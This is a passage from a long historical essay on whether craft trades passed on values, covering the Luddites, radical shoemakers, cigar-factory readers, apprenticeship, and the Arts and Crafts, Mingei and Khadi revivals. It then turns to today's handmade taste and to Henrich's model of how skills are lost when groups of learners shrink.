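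The Luddites are better evidence that artisans fought partly for standards of workmanship. From 1811, framework knitters in the Midlands broke stocking frames, although the frame was by then more than two hundred years old. They objected to masters who cut rates, hired people who had served no apprenticeship, and sold stockings cut from a wide piece of knitting and stitched up, which soon fell apart. In one of their songs they demanded "full fashioned work at the old fashioned price". In Yorkshire the croppers, who sheared the surface of woollen cloth, attacked the machines that did their job. Thompson calls Luddism the work of skilled men in small workshops. Shoddy stockings also undercut the knitters' wages, so it is now impossible to tell how far they acted from pride in their work and how far from need for the money.

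Other observers saw much less to admire in the weaving districts. In 1840, J. Fletcher wrote that the weavers, colliers and farm servants around Coventry had lived in "a state of barbarism" forty years earlier, working badly at irregular hours until Sunday schools improved them. Thompson, who was sympathetic to the weavers, took similar hours as a sign of freedom. Both relied on few witnesses. The weavers who kept diaries, wrote verse or testified to Parliament were unusual, and those who testified had a reason to idealize the past.

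Some contemporaries doubted that the work would teach good values by itself. An anonymous clergyman evidently thought weavers needed help drawing "heavenly meditations" from the various parts of their work, and he showed them how in a manual of 1766, part of which appears in *A Moral View of the Weaver's Trade, 1766*.

### Shoemakers, cigar makers and the reader

Radical politics are a good place to look for values that began in the workshop, because masters and magistrates had no wish to teach them. In "Political Shoemakers" (1980), Eric Hobsbawm and Joan Scott asked why shoemakers in so many countries had a name for radicalism. Sewing shoes was quiet, seated work that left the mind free, so shoemakers could think, argue or listen to someone read a newspaper. A Green Left review of Hobsbawm's essays describes them as poor "worker-intellectuals" whose customers were poor too. A village shoemaker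 heard about his neighbours' troubles all day, and he was fairly independent because he didn't need the squire's approval to stay in business.

Cigar makers organised the same advantage by having someone read aloud while they worked. The practice began in a Havana factory in 1865, where workers took turns reading for half an hour each, according to a history quoted by the theatre company A Noise Within. It spread with the trade to Florida, where workers in Tampa elected a reader, paid him themselves and chose what he read. Nelson and Silva (2005), in *Cigar Stories*, mention Cervantes and Zola, and the American Social History Project's *A Lector Reads to Cigar Workers* adds newspapers and radical publications, which the reader often translated into Spanish as he went. Many of the listeners couldn't read, yet they were well informed about events abroad. When owners tried to get rid of readers,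 the workers often went on strike.

Shoemaking probably didn't become a radical trade only by attracting people who were already radicals, because most learners entered as boys, placed by parents or parish officers. Hobsbawm and Scott note that the trade took many boys who were too slight or lame for heavy labour. This selected for physique, and any effect on politics would have come later, perhaps because such boys had to win respect by their wits. Prior politics is harder to rule out as an explanation for Tampa's cigar makers. Many came from Cuba, Spain and Italy, some with anarchist or nationalist politics, and workers who vote on what is read to them will tend to choose what they already like. Still, a sixteen-year-old who took the job for the wages heard the same books as everyone else.

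Alternatively, shoemakers may have been no more radical than other workers, but safer when they spoke. Thompson reprints an 1818 address in which a Manchester cotton spinner describes how the big masters had agreed not to hire anyone whose last employer hadn't discharged him. A spinner who quarrelled over wages therefore couldn't find work in the district, nor could he "travel and get work in any town" as a shoemaker, joiner or tailor could. If spinners kept quiet out of fear, historians who count radicals by trade will overestimate how much shoemaking itself changed people's views. The spinner also describes his fellow spinners as well informed, though he admits that how they managed it was almost a mystery to him.

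All three explanations are probably partly true, but the sources aren't enough to measure how much each one explains. Even if the workshop did form radicals, making shoes and cigars had little to do with it. The workers learned from one another and from the reader, which they could do because the work was quiet and they had some control over their day. Other work with those features might have formed radicals too, and a craft that lost them might have stopped doing so. Tampa's owners replaced the readers with radios in 1931, so the workers could still listen as they rolled cigars but no longer chose what they heard.

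### Seven years with a master

Apprenticeship was the main institution for passing on both skill and conduct in the older trades. A parent or a parish bound a child to a master for a term of years. The master usually provided board and training at an initial loss, which he recovered in the later years, when the apprentice could do nearly a full day's work for little or no pay. Because the apprentice often lived in the household, the master was responsible for manners and morals as well as training in the trade.

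In England, the Statute of Artificers of 1563 required a seven-year apprenticeship to practise a trade. Judges applied it only to trades that existed in 1563, so many of Manchester's manufactures escaped it, as Adam Smith complained in 1776. Artisans petitioned Parliament to keep the rule, but Parliament repealed it in 1814. Thompson treats the removal of such protections as part of a bargain in which manufacturers supported the aristocracy against reform during the wars with France and in return got rid of old laws on apprenticeship and wages.

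The repeal of the apprenticeship statute is unlikely to be when artisans' values broke down. Weavers' pay had already been falling for years, and employers had long ignored the law where they could. Engineers, printers and joiners went on taking apprentices through the rest of the century, often because their unions insisted on it. Apprenticeship survived in trades where masters still needed people who knew the whole job.

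In *Clans, Guilds, and Markets*, the economists de la Croix, Doepke and Mokyr (2016) model an economy in which the young learn tacit knowledge in person from the old, and families, clans, guilds or markets determine who learns from whom. A son taught only by his father learns what the family knows and whatever he works out himself, while an apprentice who can train with a stranger and then travel between workshops as a journeyman can compare several masters and copy the best. They argue that guilds and journeymanship spread skill beyond the family, and that this helps explain why Europe pulled ahead of regions that relied on clans.

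If values travel with skills, the same arrangement should have helped people test values too. A journeyman who had seen good work done under both a brutal master and a decent one had learned something about whether brutality was necessary. This extends the model, which is about productivity. It also depends on who was allowed to travel and compare. Ogilvie's history of the guilds documents that most of them excluded women, Jews and migrants, so the comparisons were made among people who had met the same conditions for entry. A guild could therefore spread techniques better than a clan without being any better at noticing injustice.

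### Where the values went

Thompson disputes Friedrich Engels's belief that factory hands formed the core of the labour movement from the start. In the early 1830s cotton handloom weavers alone, at about 213,000, outnumbered all the adults in Britain's textile mills. In many towns the movement's ideas and leaders came from shoemakers, weavers, saddlers, printers and building workers. By 1832 they and others had built trade unions, friendly societies, political clubs, schools and newspapers. The sociologist Craig Calhoun observes in *Industrialization and Social Radicalism* that in the middle of the century Britain was more industrial than France but less radical. The two countries differ in too many ways for this comparison to be conclusive, but it is what one would expect if the radicals came mainly from the older trades.

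Mutual aid survived most visibly. The friendly societies grew, unions paid benefits to sick and striking members, and in 1844 a group in Rochdale that included weavers opened the shop that became the model for the British co-operative movement. The idea of independence changed more. A weaver in 1795 was independent because he had a loom and plenty of customers for his labour. When weavers lost this independence, many sought it through constitutional change instead, turning to Chartism, the mass movement of 1838 to 1848 that demanded a vote for every man.

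Chapels kept up some of the artisans' learning and much of their fellowship. *Religion and Society in a Cotswold Vale* describes the Vale of Nailsworth, a weaving district in Gloucestershire where religious life centred on the Nonconformist chapel. A chapel could teach a weaver to read and to speak in public, but it could also teach him that Saint Monday, the custom of taking Monday off, was a sin. Thompson thought Methodism was bad for working people, and he quotes its founder, John Wesley, warning that lying long between warm sheets makes the flesh soft and flabby.

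Nothing really replaced artisans' control over their own time. Thompson traces how three generations of factory workers dealt with time instead. Their masters taught the first generation that time mattered, the second formed committees to campaign for a ten-hour day, and the third went on strike for overtime pay. Each step was a gain for the people concerned, and the ten-hour day became law for women and young people in textile mills in 1847. But a shorter day only limited employers' control of workers' time. The weaver who left his loom for a calving cow had chosen when to work, and no union rule could give that choice back to a person minding machines that ran off a single engine. Later in the century, the Arts and Crafts movement tried to restore that kind of work, for rather few people.

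The values most likely to outlast a trade seem to be those that people can practise outside it. Mutual aid could be organised through rules, subscriptions and a monthly meeting, and people who had never used a handloom could join. Working at one's own pace existed only in the work itself, so it disappeared with the trade. The same may be true of whatever pleasure weavers took in a good piece of cloth, though hardly any of them left a record of it.

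The timing is harder to interpret because it fits two explanations. Someone who was twenty when the trade peaked in 1820 was forty-eight when Chartism collapsed in 1848, so the movement's life roughly matches the later working life of the last big generation of weavers. The value may have faded with the people who had learned it. But real wages also began to rise at about that time, and better-fed people may have had less reason to march. One country's history isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

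### Who paid for Saint Monday

The freedom that Thompson describes belonged mostly to adult men, and he acknowledges that others suffered for it. In the Staffordshire potteries of the 1830s and 1840s, the skilled men drank through Monday and Tuesday. The women and children they relied on then had to keep up with them from Wednesday to Saturday, for fourteen and sometimes sixteen hours a day. In a Sheffield song of the late eighteenth century, a wife finds her cutler husband sitting by the fire with his pitcher on a Monday and tells him she has neither soap nor tea.

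Children worked in the cottages long before they worked in the mills. The manufacturer William Radcliffe, in a passage from 1828 reproduced by the Modern History Sourcebook, recalled with approval that spinning and weaving at home had offered work to everyone "from the age of seven to eighty". Each weaver needed six to eight workers to prepare and spin the yarn. Few people campaigned against child labour at home, perhaps because the employer was the child's own father and outsiders could not see the work. Mills gathered the children in one building where visitors could count them, and in 1833 Parliament banned most textile mills from employing children under nine and appointed inspectors. Thompson says that factories made exploitation more transparent, and child labour is the plainest example. Conditions in the mills were often worse than in the cottages, but the mills helped people see that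 a practice they had long accepted was wrong.

Machines also made cloth much cheaper, which mattered to families who owned one shirt each. In Allen's model, a standard piece of printing cloth sold for 300 pence in the weavers' golden age and would have cost 245 pence if the weavers had earned no premium, so poor customers had been helping to pay for the weavers' independence.

Factory work may even have produced values of its own. An old potter and lay preacher, whose 1903 memoir Thompson quotes, thought that machinery taught people to calculate. In the cotton towns, he wrote, everyone knew how many yards a machine made in a given number of hours, and he believed the great co-operative societies would never have grown so large without that way of thinking. In the potteries, where men idled on Monday and expected to make up the work by Saturday, people "lived like children". He favoured temperance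 and disliked Saint Monday, which probably biased his judgment. But if he was even half right, factory work contributed as much to the co-operative movement as home weaving did.

### A trade's collapse as a source of values

The old trades seem to have mattered more as places where people formed new values than as places that preserved old ones. They passed on bad customs along with good ones, so a boy who learned to help a sick workmate also learned that women waited while men drank. Their best-known contributions to later life, the union, the co-operative shop and the demand for a universal male vote, were mostly new, and many date from the decades when the trades were in trouble. Historical Materialism's *The emergence of the working class as a learning process* describes the rise of the working class as learning that began in a conflict between new norms of competition and older popular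 values. On this view, people learned from the loss itself, although they needed the older values to feel it as a loss.

The weavers also tested one of their own values, in roughly the way Dewey described. They had thought of independence as having a loom at home and no master. After 1815 they still had their looms and no foreman, but they were going hungry. Many concluded that a man who can't refuse a bad price isn't independent, even if he owns his loom, and they turned to unions and the campaign for the vote. Experience taught them this more clearly than a clergyman's manual could have, but it was a brutal way to learn. By 1835 the purchasing power of a weaver's earnings had been far below its old level for most of twenty years.

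This history counts against the claim that nothing can replace a lost practice. Factory workers had far less control over their day than the weavers had, yet they went on to run strong unions because the mills needed them. An engine could drive the looms but couldn't mend a broken thread, so an owner lost money every day of a strike. The weavers of 1826 had no such leverage. They could break the looms, but they couldn't stop production by staying at home, and Parliament felt free to ignore them. Their children recovered some influence by moving to work that machines still couldn't do.

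## Did craft revivals bring the old values back?

By 1853 power looms wove almost all of Britain's cotton cloth, and most of the handloom weavers were gone. That year, in *The Nature of Gothic*, the art critic John Ruskin told English readers that the accurate mouldings and perfect polish they were proud of in their living rooms were signs of slavery. He saw the ugly goblins on an old cathedral as signs of the "life and liberty" of the men who carved them.

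Over the next hundred years, three movements influenced by Ruskin tried to revive hand work. They wanted to change people as well as products, so their history offers some evidence on whether a society can recover a craft's values by reviving the craft.

| | Arts and Crafts | Mingei | Khadi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where and when | Britain, mainly 1880s to 1910s | Japan, from 1925 | India, from about 1918 |
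| Leading figures | William Morris, C. R. Ashbee | Yanagi Soetsu | M. K. Gandhi |
| Aim | Freedom and pleasure in work | Respect for the beauty of ordinary, anonymous things | Income for villages and training in self-rule |
| Method | Workshops, guilds and schools | Collecting, writing and a museum | Daily spinning and a boycott of foreign cloth |

A craft revival can save skills, change people's taste or achieve its moral and political goals, and these movements did much better at some than at others.

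### Ruskin's goblins

In *The Stones of Venice*, Ruskin argues that workers can't invent while they are worrying about sharp edges, so buyers who insist on a perfect finish make them stop thinking. He imagines a man who can carve any given line quickly and precisely. Asked to think of a better line, the man hesitates and will probably make a mistake, but Ruskin says you have "made a man of him", when before he was only a tool. The old Venetian glassmakers made muddy, clumsily cut glass, but they thought of a new design for every piece.

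Ruskin therefore asked buyers not to encourage the manufacture of unnecessary things that take no invention, not to demand an exact finish for its own sake, and not to pay for copies except to preserve a record of great works. Buying glass beads broke the first of these rules. The men who made them spent all day chopping glass rods into pieces, their hands shaking with the motion, and Ruskin told young ladies who bought the beads that they were engaged in the slave trade.

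Ruskin was wrong, as well as offensive, to call the English worker's condition a thousand times more bitter than that of "the scourged African" at a time when American slaveholders could sell a man's children. His idea of freedom would not have satisfied the weavers who campaigned for the vote either, since he thought that obeying a master was often "the best kind of liberty". His evidence was also weak. A crude goblin could have been carved by someone with a free mind or by someone in a hurry, and Ruskin had no carver's own account from which to tell the difference.

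Ruskin's followers mostly ignored his praise of obedience and kept his complaint about divided work. In a later passage of *The Nature of Gothic*, he objects that society wants one man always thinking and another always working, when both should do some of each.

### Who could afford honest work?

William Morris, a designer and poet who later became a revolutionary socialist, read Ruskin's chapter as a young man and reprinted it in 1892. In *Preface to The Nature of Gothic by John Ruskin*, he took its lesson to be that art expresses "man's pleasure in labour".

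In an 1888 lecture, *Art and its Producers*, Morris described how he thought such pleasure had once arisen. A carpenter makes a chest for a goldsmith, who makes a cup for the carpenter. Each makes what he would want for himself, because he understands how the other lives. Morris doubted that demand alone could restore this arrangement, because workers were too poor to buy good things and the rich bought much that they didn't need. In *The Revival of Handicraft*, published the same year, he complained from his own experience as a customer that furniture without the usual sham ornament cost twice as much, because it had to be made by hand.

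Morris's own firm did better commercially than this suggests. Harvey, Press and Maclean (2020) report in *Business in the Creative Life of William Morris* that its sales grew from £3,000 in 1868 to £140,000 in 1894. It decorated country houses for earls and financiers, but it also sold wallpaper, linoleum and machine-made carpets to the middle classes. Its cheapest printed fabrics cost £0.07 a yard and its most expensive silks £2.25. The common criticism that Morris made things only for the rich is therefore too strong, although few labourers could have bought even the cheap lines.

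Harvey and colleagues also describe how the firm made its goods, and its methods fit Morris's ideals less well. At the firm's works in Merton Abbey, Surrey, printers and weavers carried out patterns by Morris and a few other designers, under a manager who enforced standards meticulously. Most of them were copying, by Ruskin's test. At least one man, J. H. Dearle, moved from making to designing. He supervised the weaving and printing, learned design from Morris, and became the firm's chief designer after Morris died. Merton Abbey may have been a pleasant place to work, but it gave most of the others little scope for invention.

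Morris called the craft workshops of his day "elegant little schemes" that commerce would destroy, and he thought only a society of equals could choose to work by hand. But he welcomed the workshops as a protest, and because they might preserve methods of work that no society should lose.

### A guild moves to the country

In December 1887 the young architect Charles Robert Ashbee told Morris about his plan for a craft guild in the East End of London. Rowbotham writes in *Arts, Crafts & Socialism* that Morris derided the plan because he didn't believe so small an experiment could help the unemployed. Ashbee went ahead anyway. He had been reading Ruskin aloud to a class of working men and boys, the class had taken up design, and in June 1888 it became the Guild and School of Handicraft, with about five members.

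Ashbee came closer than Ruskin or Morris to saying that workshops form values. In a passage Landow reproduces, he writes that when a small group of men learn to trust one another and understand each other's limitations, they develop a character that shows in what they make. He chose recruits partly by his sense of their character. William Hardiman was earning 15 shillings a week pushing a barrow of cat's meat when Ashbee noticed how faithfully he had copied a Donatello in an evening class.

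An exhibition by King's College, Cambridge describes the guild's life outside work, which included Wednesday suppers followed by songs, summer trips in which apprentices rowed and camped along rivers, and productions of Elizabethan and Jacobean plays. Ashbee believed that good craftsmanship required a healthy workplace, and in 1902 he moved the guild to Chipping Campden, a half-empty wool town in the Cotswolds. The members had voted for the move by a clear majority, according to Queen's University Library's *Case four*. About 150 men, women and children went, increasing the town's population by roughly a tenth. They set up in a disused silk mill, and Ashbee built a swimming pool and started another school.

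Court Barn's *C.R. Ashbee and the Guild* reports that sales began to fall in about 1904 and that the company went into liquidation over the winter of 1907–08. Sending silver and furniture to London was expensive, and customers had developed a taste for antiques, many of which were actually newly made. With more than seventy workers, the guild was also larger than its rivals and had more wages to pay. Chipping Campden had no other workshop where a silversmith without orders could work for a few months, as he presumably could have in London.

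Competition from the London store Liberty and others shows a flaw in Ruskin's rules for buyers. A buyer who judges by appearance cannot tell which workers were free once manufacturers can imitate the signs of free work. The guild left hammer marks on its silver to show that a person had made it. Liberty sold cheaper versions of the guild's designs, so customers could have the look without supporting the guild.

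The guild saved some skills. A few men stayed on under their own names, including the silversmith George Hart, whose family has carried on the trade in the mill. But Ashbee had expected his trainees to found their own guilds, and *Early Craft Education and the Endeavour of C.R. Ashbee* (2005) reports that none did. Several of those who left became craft teachers or ran technical institutes. Ashbee admitted that leaving had meant "in almost every case abandoning the craft".

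This is a poor result for someone who hopes workshop values last. What the guildsmen had learned to care about rarely kept them at the bench once the guild stopped paying them. They may have remained more trusting or more careful than other men, but no one followed them to find out.

### Famous makers of anonymous pots

The philosopher Yanagi Soetsu and the potters Hamada Shoji and Kawai Kanjiro coined the word *mingei*, meaning "people's craft", in 1925. Yanagi collected cheap things that country people used every day, and in 1936 he opened the Japan Folk Crafts Museum in Tokyo to display them. In *The Unknown Craftsman* (1972), a collection of his essays adapted by the English potter Bernard Leach, he argues that such things are beautiful because their makers weren't trying to be artists. One of his examples is the Kizaemon tea bowl, which Japanese tea masters treasure. Yanagi believed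 that a poor Korean potter had made it quickly as an ordinary food bowl, although scholars still dispute what such bowls were for.

Yanagi had read Ruskin and Morris, but he explained rough work in nearly the opposite way. Ruskin thought an irregular carving showed an individual mind inventing, whereas Yanagi thought an irregular bowl showed that the potter had made so many bowls that he had stopped thinking about himself. Yanagi connected this with Pure Land Buddhism, in which believers rely on a power outside themselves for salvation. Both men were confident they could infer a dead maker's state of mind from an object, and their disagreement is a good reason to doubt that anyone can do this.

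The movement's leaders were not anonymous. Hamada left his pots unsigned, but he signed the wooden boxes they came in, and collectors paid more because of his name. In 1955 the Japanese government named him one of its first "living national treasures". Kawai refused such honours but became famous too. Yanagi answered this paradox by arguing that modern craftsmen had lost the old innocence and needed gifted individuals to guide them until it returned. That could justify a famous teacher for a generation or so, but it is hard to see how ordinary potters could become unselfconscious while admirers watched them work.

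Visitors to Onta, a small pottery village on the island of Kyushu, may even have weakened what they admired. The potters there dug their own clay, crushed it with hammers driven by the stream, and shared a kiln. Yanagi visited in 1931 and praised the place, and in the folk-craft boom after the Second World War city people bought all the pots it could make. The anthropologist Brian Moeran lived in the village in the 1970s and described the effects in *Lost Innocence* (1984). The skills survived and the pots still looked right, but potting had become much more profitable than farming, households relied on one another less, and some potters began to gain individual reputations.

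Mingei was most successful at changing taste. Many Japanese people learned to value kitchen jars that their grandparents would have thrown out, and kilns that might have closed found new customers. Its moral results are harder to judge. Yanagi used his love of Korean craft to criticise Japan's harsh rule over Korea, which took some courage, but Korean critics have since objected to his describing their art as one of sorrow.

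Leach took many of the same ideas to England, where he and Hamada set up a pottery at St Ives in 1920. He became a leading figure in studio craft, in which one person designs, makes and sells objects under their own name. Studio potters kept up hand throwing and wood firing after factories no longer needed these methods. They also turned the jug from an everyday farmhouse object into a gallery piece that buyers are often afraid to use.

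### Half an hour at the wheel

Gandhi read Ruskin's *Unto This Last* on a train in South Africa in 1904 and said it changed his life. In *Hind Swaraj* (1909) he condemned machinery. He came to see hand spinning as the cure for India's poverty at a time when he could not remember ever having seen a spinning wheel. Years later, when he wanted to learn to spin, his colleague Gangaben Majmudar had to search Gujarat for wheels, which she found stored away in lofts.

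Khadi is hand-spun, hand-woven cloth. Gandhi promoted it for economic reasons, since Indian farmers had little to do for months each year and the country bought much of its cloth from Lancashire's mills. But he also prescribed spinning to lawyers and politicians who didn't need the money. His word for self-rule, *swaraj*, meant control of oneself as well as national independence. He thought that people who kept up a dull daily task, the same for rich and poor, would develop the discipline and fellow feeling that a free country needed. None of the other revivals used a craft so deliberately to form values.

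Few people took up hand-spinning for long. In 1924 the Indian National Congress, the main independence party, agreed to require 2,000 yards of yarn a month from each member, but within a year it let them pay a small subscription instead. Gandhi's pamphlet *Constructive Programme* reports that in 1940 about 275,000 villagers earned roughly 3.5 million rupees by making khadi, or hand-spun cloth. That was fewer than one Indian in a thousand, and they earned less than 13 rupees each on average for the year. These figures leave out people who spun only for themselves.

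The poet Rabindranath Tagore objected in 1925 that spinning would do nothing for the mind, because a person can turn a wheel all day without judgement or thought. Ruskin's complaint about the bead makers was similar. Gandhi replied that he was asking for only half an hour a day and that nobody had to give up other work. That is a reasonable reply, but half an hour of simple spinning is barely a slow practice. If it changed people, it must have done so through self-discipline and solidarity rather than the pursuit of excellence.

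Gandhi came to doubt that his campaign to revive hand-spinning had worked. In 1944 he told leaders of the spinners' association that people had taken up spinning without understanding its connection with non-violence, and that he was partly to blame. He wanted those who wore khadi, the hand-spun cloth, to spin and those who spun to wear it. Instead, poor women had been spinning for wages while better-off nationalists bought the cloth.

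Khadi was more successful as a symbol. The historian Lisa Trivedi argues in *Clothing Gandhi's Nation* (2007) that it let people from different regions and castes show that they belonged to one movement. Even people who couldn't read would understand the political statement made by a crowd in white homespun. India became independent in 1947, although no one can say how much khadi contributed. The killings at Partition that year show how few people had absorbed non-violence. Subsidies later kept many spinners at work. White khadi became the usual dress of politicians, including corrupt ones, and at the end of 2021 the government changed its rules to allow national flags of machine-made polyester.

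### What outlived the workshops

All three movements saved some skills for small numbers of people, but they changed taste far more widely. A writer cited by Harvey and colleagues said that by 1882 every "artistic" middle-class household in London had to own something from Morris's firm. *William Morris, Cultural Leadership, and the Dynamics of Taste* (2011) traces how this taste crossed class boundaries and passed to later generations through Morris's disciples. One of them, the architect W. R. Lethaby, ran London's Central School of Arts and Crafts, which opened in 1896 and influenced design teaching across Europe. By 1911, Ashbee was urging schools to work more closely with industry and had come to accept that machines could make beautiful things.

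The movement also contributed a good deal to building conservation. Morris founded the Society for the Protection of Ancient Buildings in 1877 to stop architects from scraping and "restoring" medieval churches. In 1894, after the demolition of a seventeenth-century manor house in east London, Ashbee set up a committee to record the city's old buildings, and two years later he joined the council of the new National Trust. These organizations protected old buildings more effectively than the guild had supported working craftsmen.

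Ruskin also had a large influence on British socialism, though he refused to join Morris's party. When the journalist W. T. Stead asked the Labour MPs elected in 1906 which books had shaped them, they named Ruskin more often than any other author. But the labour movement didn't adopt the aim Morris cared about most, which was to make labour more joyful. Rowbotham observes that by the late 1930s British and American workers were bargaining for higher wages and shorter hours instead.

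Most of this influence spread through books, lectures, shops and committees. Ruskin, who did not earn his living as a craftsman, probably changed more people's values by writing about carving than Ashbee's guild did by carving. Gandhi got the idea from a book, and Ashbee's guild began as a reading group. This counts against the view that people can acquire a practice's values only by taking part in it. But readers may have absorbed those values less fully, since a person can learn from Ruskin to admire free workmanship without learning to tell a good joint from a bad one or wanting to make one.

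### The present taste for the handmade

In 1888 Morris noticed a fashion for plain hand-spun cloth and hand-knitted stockings among people tired of factory goods. Something similar is happening in response to AI. Elton (2026), a cultural researcher who founded a British craft prize, describes people who see sourdough, ink and woodwork as an antidote to machine-made videos.

Enthusiasm for craft is better documented than demand for it. Elton gives no sales figures for craft, and notes that AI soap operas about talking fruit have gained billions of views in a few months. *The Handmade Effect* (Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer, 2015), which predates current AI systems, reports experiments in which people found products more attractive when they believed the products were handmade, partly because handmade things seemed to contain love. Buyers preferred them as gifts for people they loved, but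 not for more distant acquaintances. Sales across the marketplaces owned by Etsy, a company known for handmade goods, fell from about $13.5 billion in 2021 to about $12.6 billion in 2024, while image generators were spreading. These figures show no surge in demand, but they don't prove that interest in craft declined, because the pandemic had inflated the 2021 figure and Etsy also carries vintage and factory-made goods.

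Elton himself raises the objection that this is a luxury taste. He thinks a life built around craft requires either a hidden fortune or a lower standard of living, and that it can't spread to everyone. He proposes combining craft with machines. Robots at the American company Monumental Labs make the rough cuts on statues before stonemasons finish them, and some luthiers who can't find apprentices use computer-controlled mills to try riskier designs.

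This could make carved stone affordable again, which would have pleased Morris. But Elton praises the robots for taking over "apprentice toil", and beginners may learn how stone breaks, and why masons care about it, by making those rough cuts. If so, the method preserves the statues and today's masons but leaves the next generation without a way to start.

### When nobody has to do it

Handloom weavers depended on weaving for their living. Many people who now take up weaving have another income and can stop whenever they like, which might change what the work teaches them.

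Practising a craft by choice should help in some ways. A weaver who needs the money has a reason to skimp, like MacIntyre's child who plays chess only for candy. Someone who doesn't need it can spend an extra week on a joint or refuse an order for shoddy work. Choice also spares people the miseries of the old trades, such as being bound as an apprentice to a brutal master.

A learner who can leave at any time may do so just when a teacher says the work isn't good enough. MacIntyre thinks beginners have to let others overrule their taste for a while, and paying customers on a weekend course may not accept that. Some will, as amateur musicians and athletes do, so people can care about standards without depending on a wage. But needing a wage may keep people in a craft who would never have chosen it, and the work has the most room to change their values, because volunteers are likely to care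 about craft before they start.

Values that come from needing other people are harder to revive. The sea fishermen in Bahia probably became more cooperative because they depended on a crew, and the Onta households cooperated less once pottery money made each of them more secure. Ashbee tried to create comradeship with suppers, songs and plays, and he seems to have succeeded while the orders lasted. Hobby weavers can enjoy each other's company just as much, but they don't depend on each other for a living.

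## Can a practice survive once nobody needs its products?

People who weave or carve by choice can stop at any time, so a craft that depends on them may end up with very few learners. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich models how the number of learners affects a skill. He wanted to explain why Tasmanians seemed to have lost useful skills after rising seas separated their island from Australia, between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago.

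### How a skill wears away

In the model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group, such as the best net maker. Most learners end up worse than that person, because they can't see everything an expert does and they misunderstand some of what they see. A few do better through luck or a useful mistake, and the next generation copies the best of them. Each generation, the average skill in the group changes by:

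−α + β(ε + ln N)

Here α is how far a typical learner falls short of the expert, β is how much learners differ in what they pick up, N is the number of learners, and ε is a constant of about 0.577. Copying losses lower the average, while a large and varied group raises it because such a group is more likely to include someone who matches or beats the expert.

The two effects cancel out and the skill holds its level when N = e^(α/β − ε). If α is seven times β, about 616 learners can keep the skill going. If α is nine times β, it takes about 4,550. Each time α/β rises by one, the group has to be about 2.7 times as large.

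Henrich starts from an estimate of 4,000 Tasmanians when Europeans arrived. He leaves out children and older people and assumes that men and women learned different skills, which gives about 800 learners. By his formula, that many people can maintain any skill with a ratio below about 7.3. Harder skills get worse until people replace them with something simpler, while easy ones may keep improving. If people mostly copy their parents and only occasionally copy the best expert, the skill changes in the same direction, but more slowly.

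Nobody has measured α and β for a real craft, so 616 is not the minimum number of joiners a country needs. The formula is more useful for comparing ways of teaching. A course that trains every student identically should reduce copying losses, but it may also reduce the differences between students that lead to improvements. Such a course helps a small craft only if it reduces α by a larger proportion than β.

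The model is about skill, but one of Henrich's examples also involves what people want. Fish bones suggest that Tasmanians once ate a lot of fish, but the bones disappear from the record about 3,800 years ago. European visitors later reported that Tasmanians refused fish and were disgusted by the idea of eating it. If their ancestors had lost the ability to catch fish, the taste for it had gone too, so nobody would have missed it.

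### The argument over Tasmania

Critics dispute much of this evidence. Some archaeologists think the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals that people had butchered. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, note that bone points are the only type of artefact Tasmanians are known to have given up. Making one meant breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface, which is easier than weaving baskets or building bark canoes, and Tasmanians went on doing both. If the population had enough learners to keep making canoes, it should also have had enough to keep making bone points.

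Henrich contrasted about 24 Tasmanian tools with hundreds more on the mainland. In *The empirical case against the 'demographic turn' in Palaeolithic archaeology* (2016), Collard, Vaesen and colleagues report much smaller differences. In the available counts, the Tasmanians had 11 tools, the Tiwi of northern Australia 10 and the Arrernte of central Australia 16.

The wider evidence is mixed. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size against at least one other explanation, such as the risk of running out of food. Two, both of people who produced their own food, found that larger populations had more complex tools. One of these, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), covered 40 farming and herding groups. The six studies of hunter-gatherers found no such effect.

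Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the number of people who share information matters, rather than the number in a census. Small groups that visit one another may form one large pool of learners. This is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to test, because hardly anyone has recorded who learned from whom. Henrich and colleagues also cite experiments in which larger groups did better. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports the opposite for paper planes. The planes improved over the experimental generations when people saw one earlier plane, but not when they saw two or four, perhaps because they had too much to remember.

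Vaesen (2012), in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, had earlier found that Henrich's model largely held up under different assumptions. So it is still plausible that a shrinking group risks losing its hardest skills, even though Tasmania is a poor example.

Modern crafts give another reason not to take the thresholds literally. When Leo Rowsome died in 1970, Ireland may have had only one other maker of uilleann pipes, yet the craft recovered. Specialists practise far more than people who do a little of everything, and later pipe makers had old instruments to study and players who could tell whether a set was good.

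### Kayaks from Baffin Island

The Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland lost several skills within a few years. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older people, who knew the most. Custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions, so there were fewer tools left to copy. The explorers Elisha Kane and Isaac Hayes, who wintered there in 1853 and 1861, reported that the community had no kayaks, bows and arrows, or leisters (pronged fishing spears). People couldn't hunt caribou, hunted seals for only part of the year, and caught few of the char in the local streams. The population was shrinking.

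The Polar Inuit remembered all of these tools but couldn't make them. In about 1862 a group of Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing skills. The Polar Inuit adopted them immediately, and their population began to grow. Around 1900 they were still building large, broad kayaks like those of Baffin Island. Over the next fifty years the kayaks returned to the slimmer West Greenland design.

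People here still wanted kayaks for about forty years after they had lost the ability to build them. Wanting kayaks was not enough to bring the skill back, and they relearned it only when people who still had it came from Baffin Island to teach them. If every Inuit community had given up kayaks in the same decade, nobody could have taught them.

That possibility matters more now than in the nineteenth century, because one piece of software can take over the same task in every country within a few years. But the Polar Inuit had no manuals, films or museum collections. A modern learner could start with all of these and would probably do better, though tacit knowledge would still be hard to recover.

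### Watches that keep worse time

Swiss watchmakers kept their craft after losing the practical reason for it. In 1945 they had more than 80 per cent of the world market, according to Works in Progress' *Watch men*. Then the Japanese company Seiko perfected the quartz watch, which keeps time by counting the vibrations of a crystal. Even a cheap quartz watch is more accurate than a fine mechanical one.

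*Technology Reemergence* (Raffaelli, 2019) traces the decline and recovery of Swiss watchmaking. The Swiss share of the world's watch exports by value fell from 55 to roughly 30 per cent in about a decade, and by 1983 the industry had lost two-thirds of its jobs in Switzerland. That year the historian David Landes published a farewell to the master craftsmen. By 2008 the Swiss share was back at 55 per cent, and mechanical watches had led the recovery.

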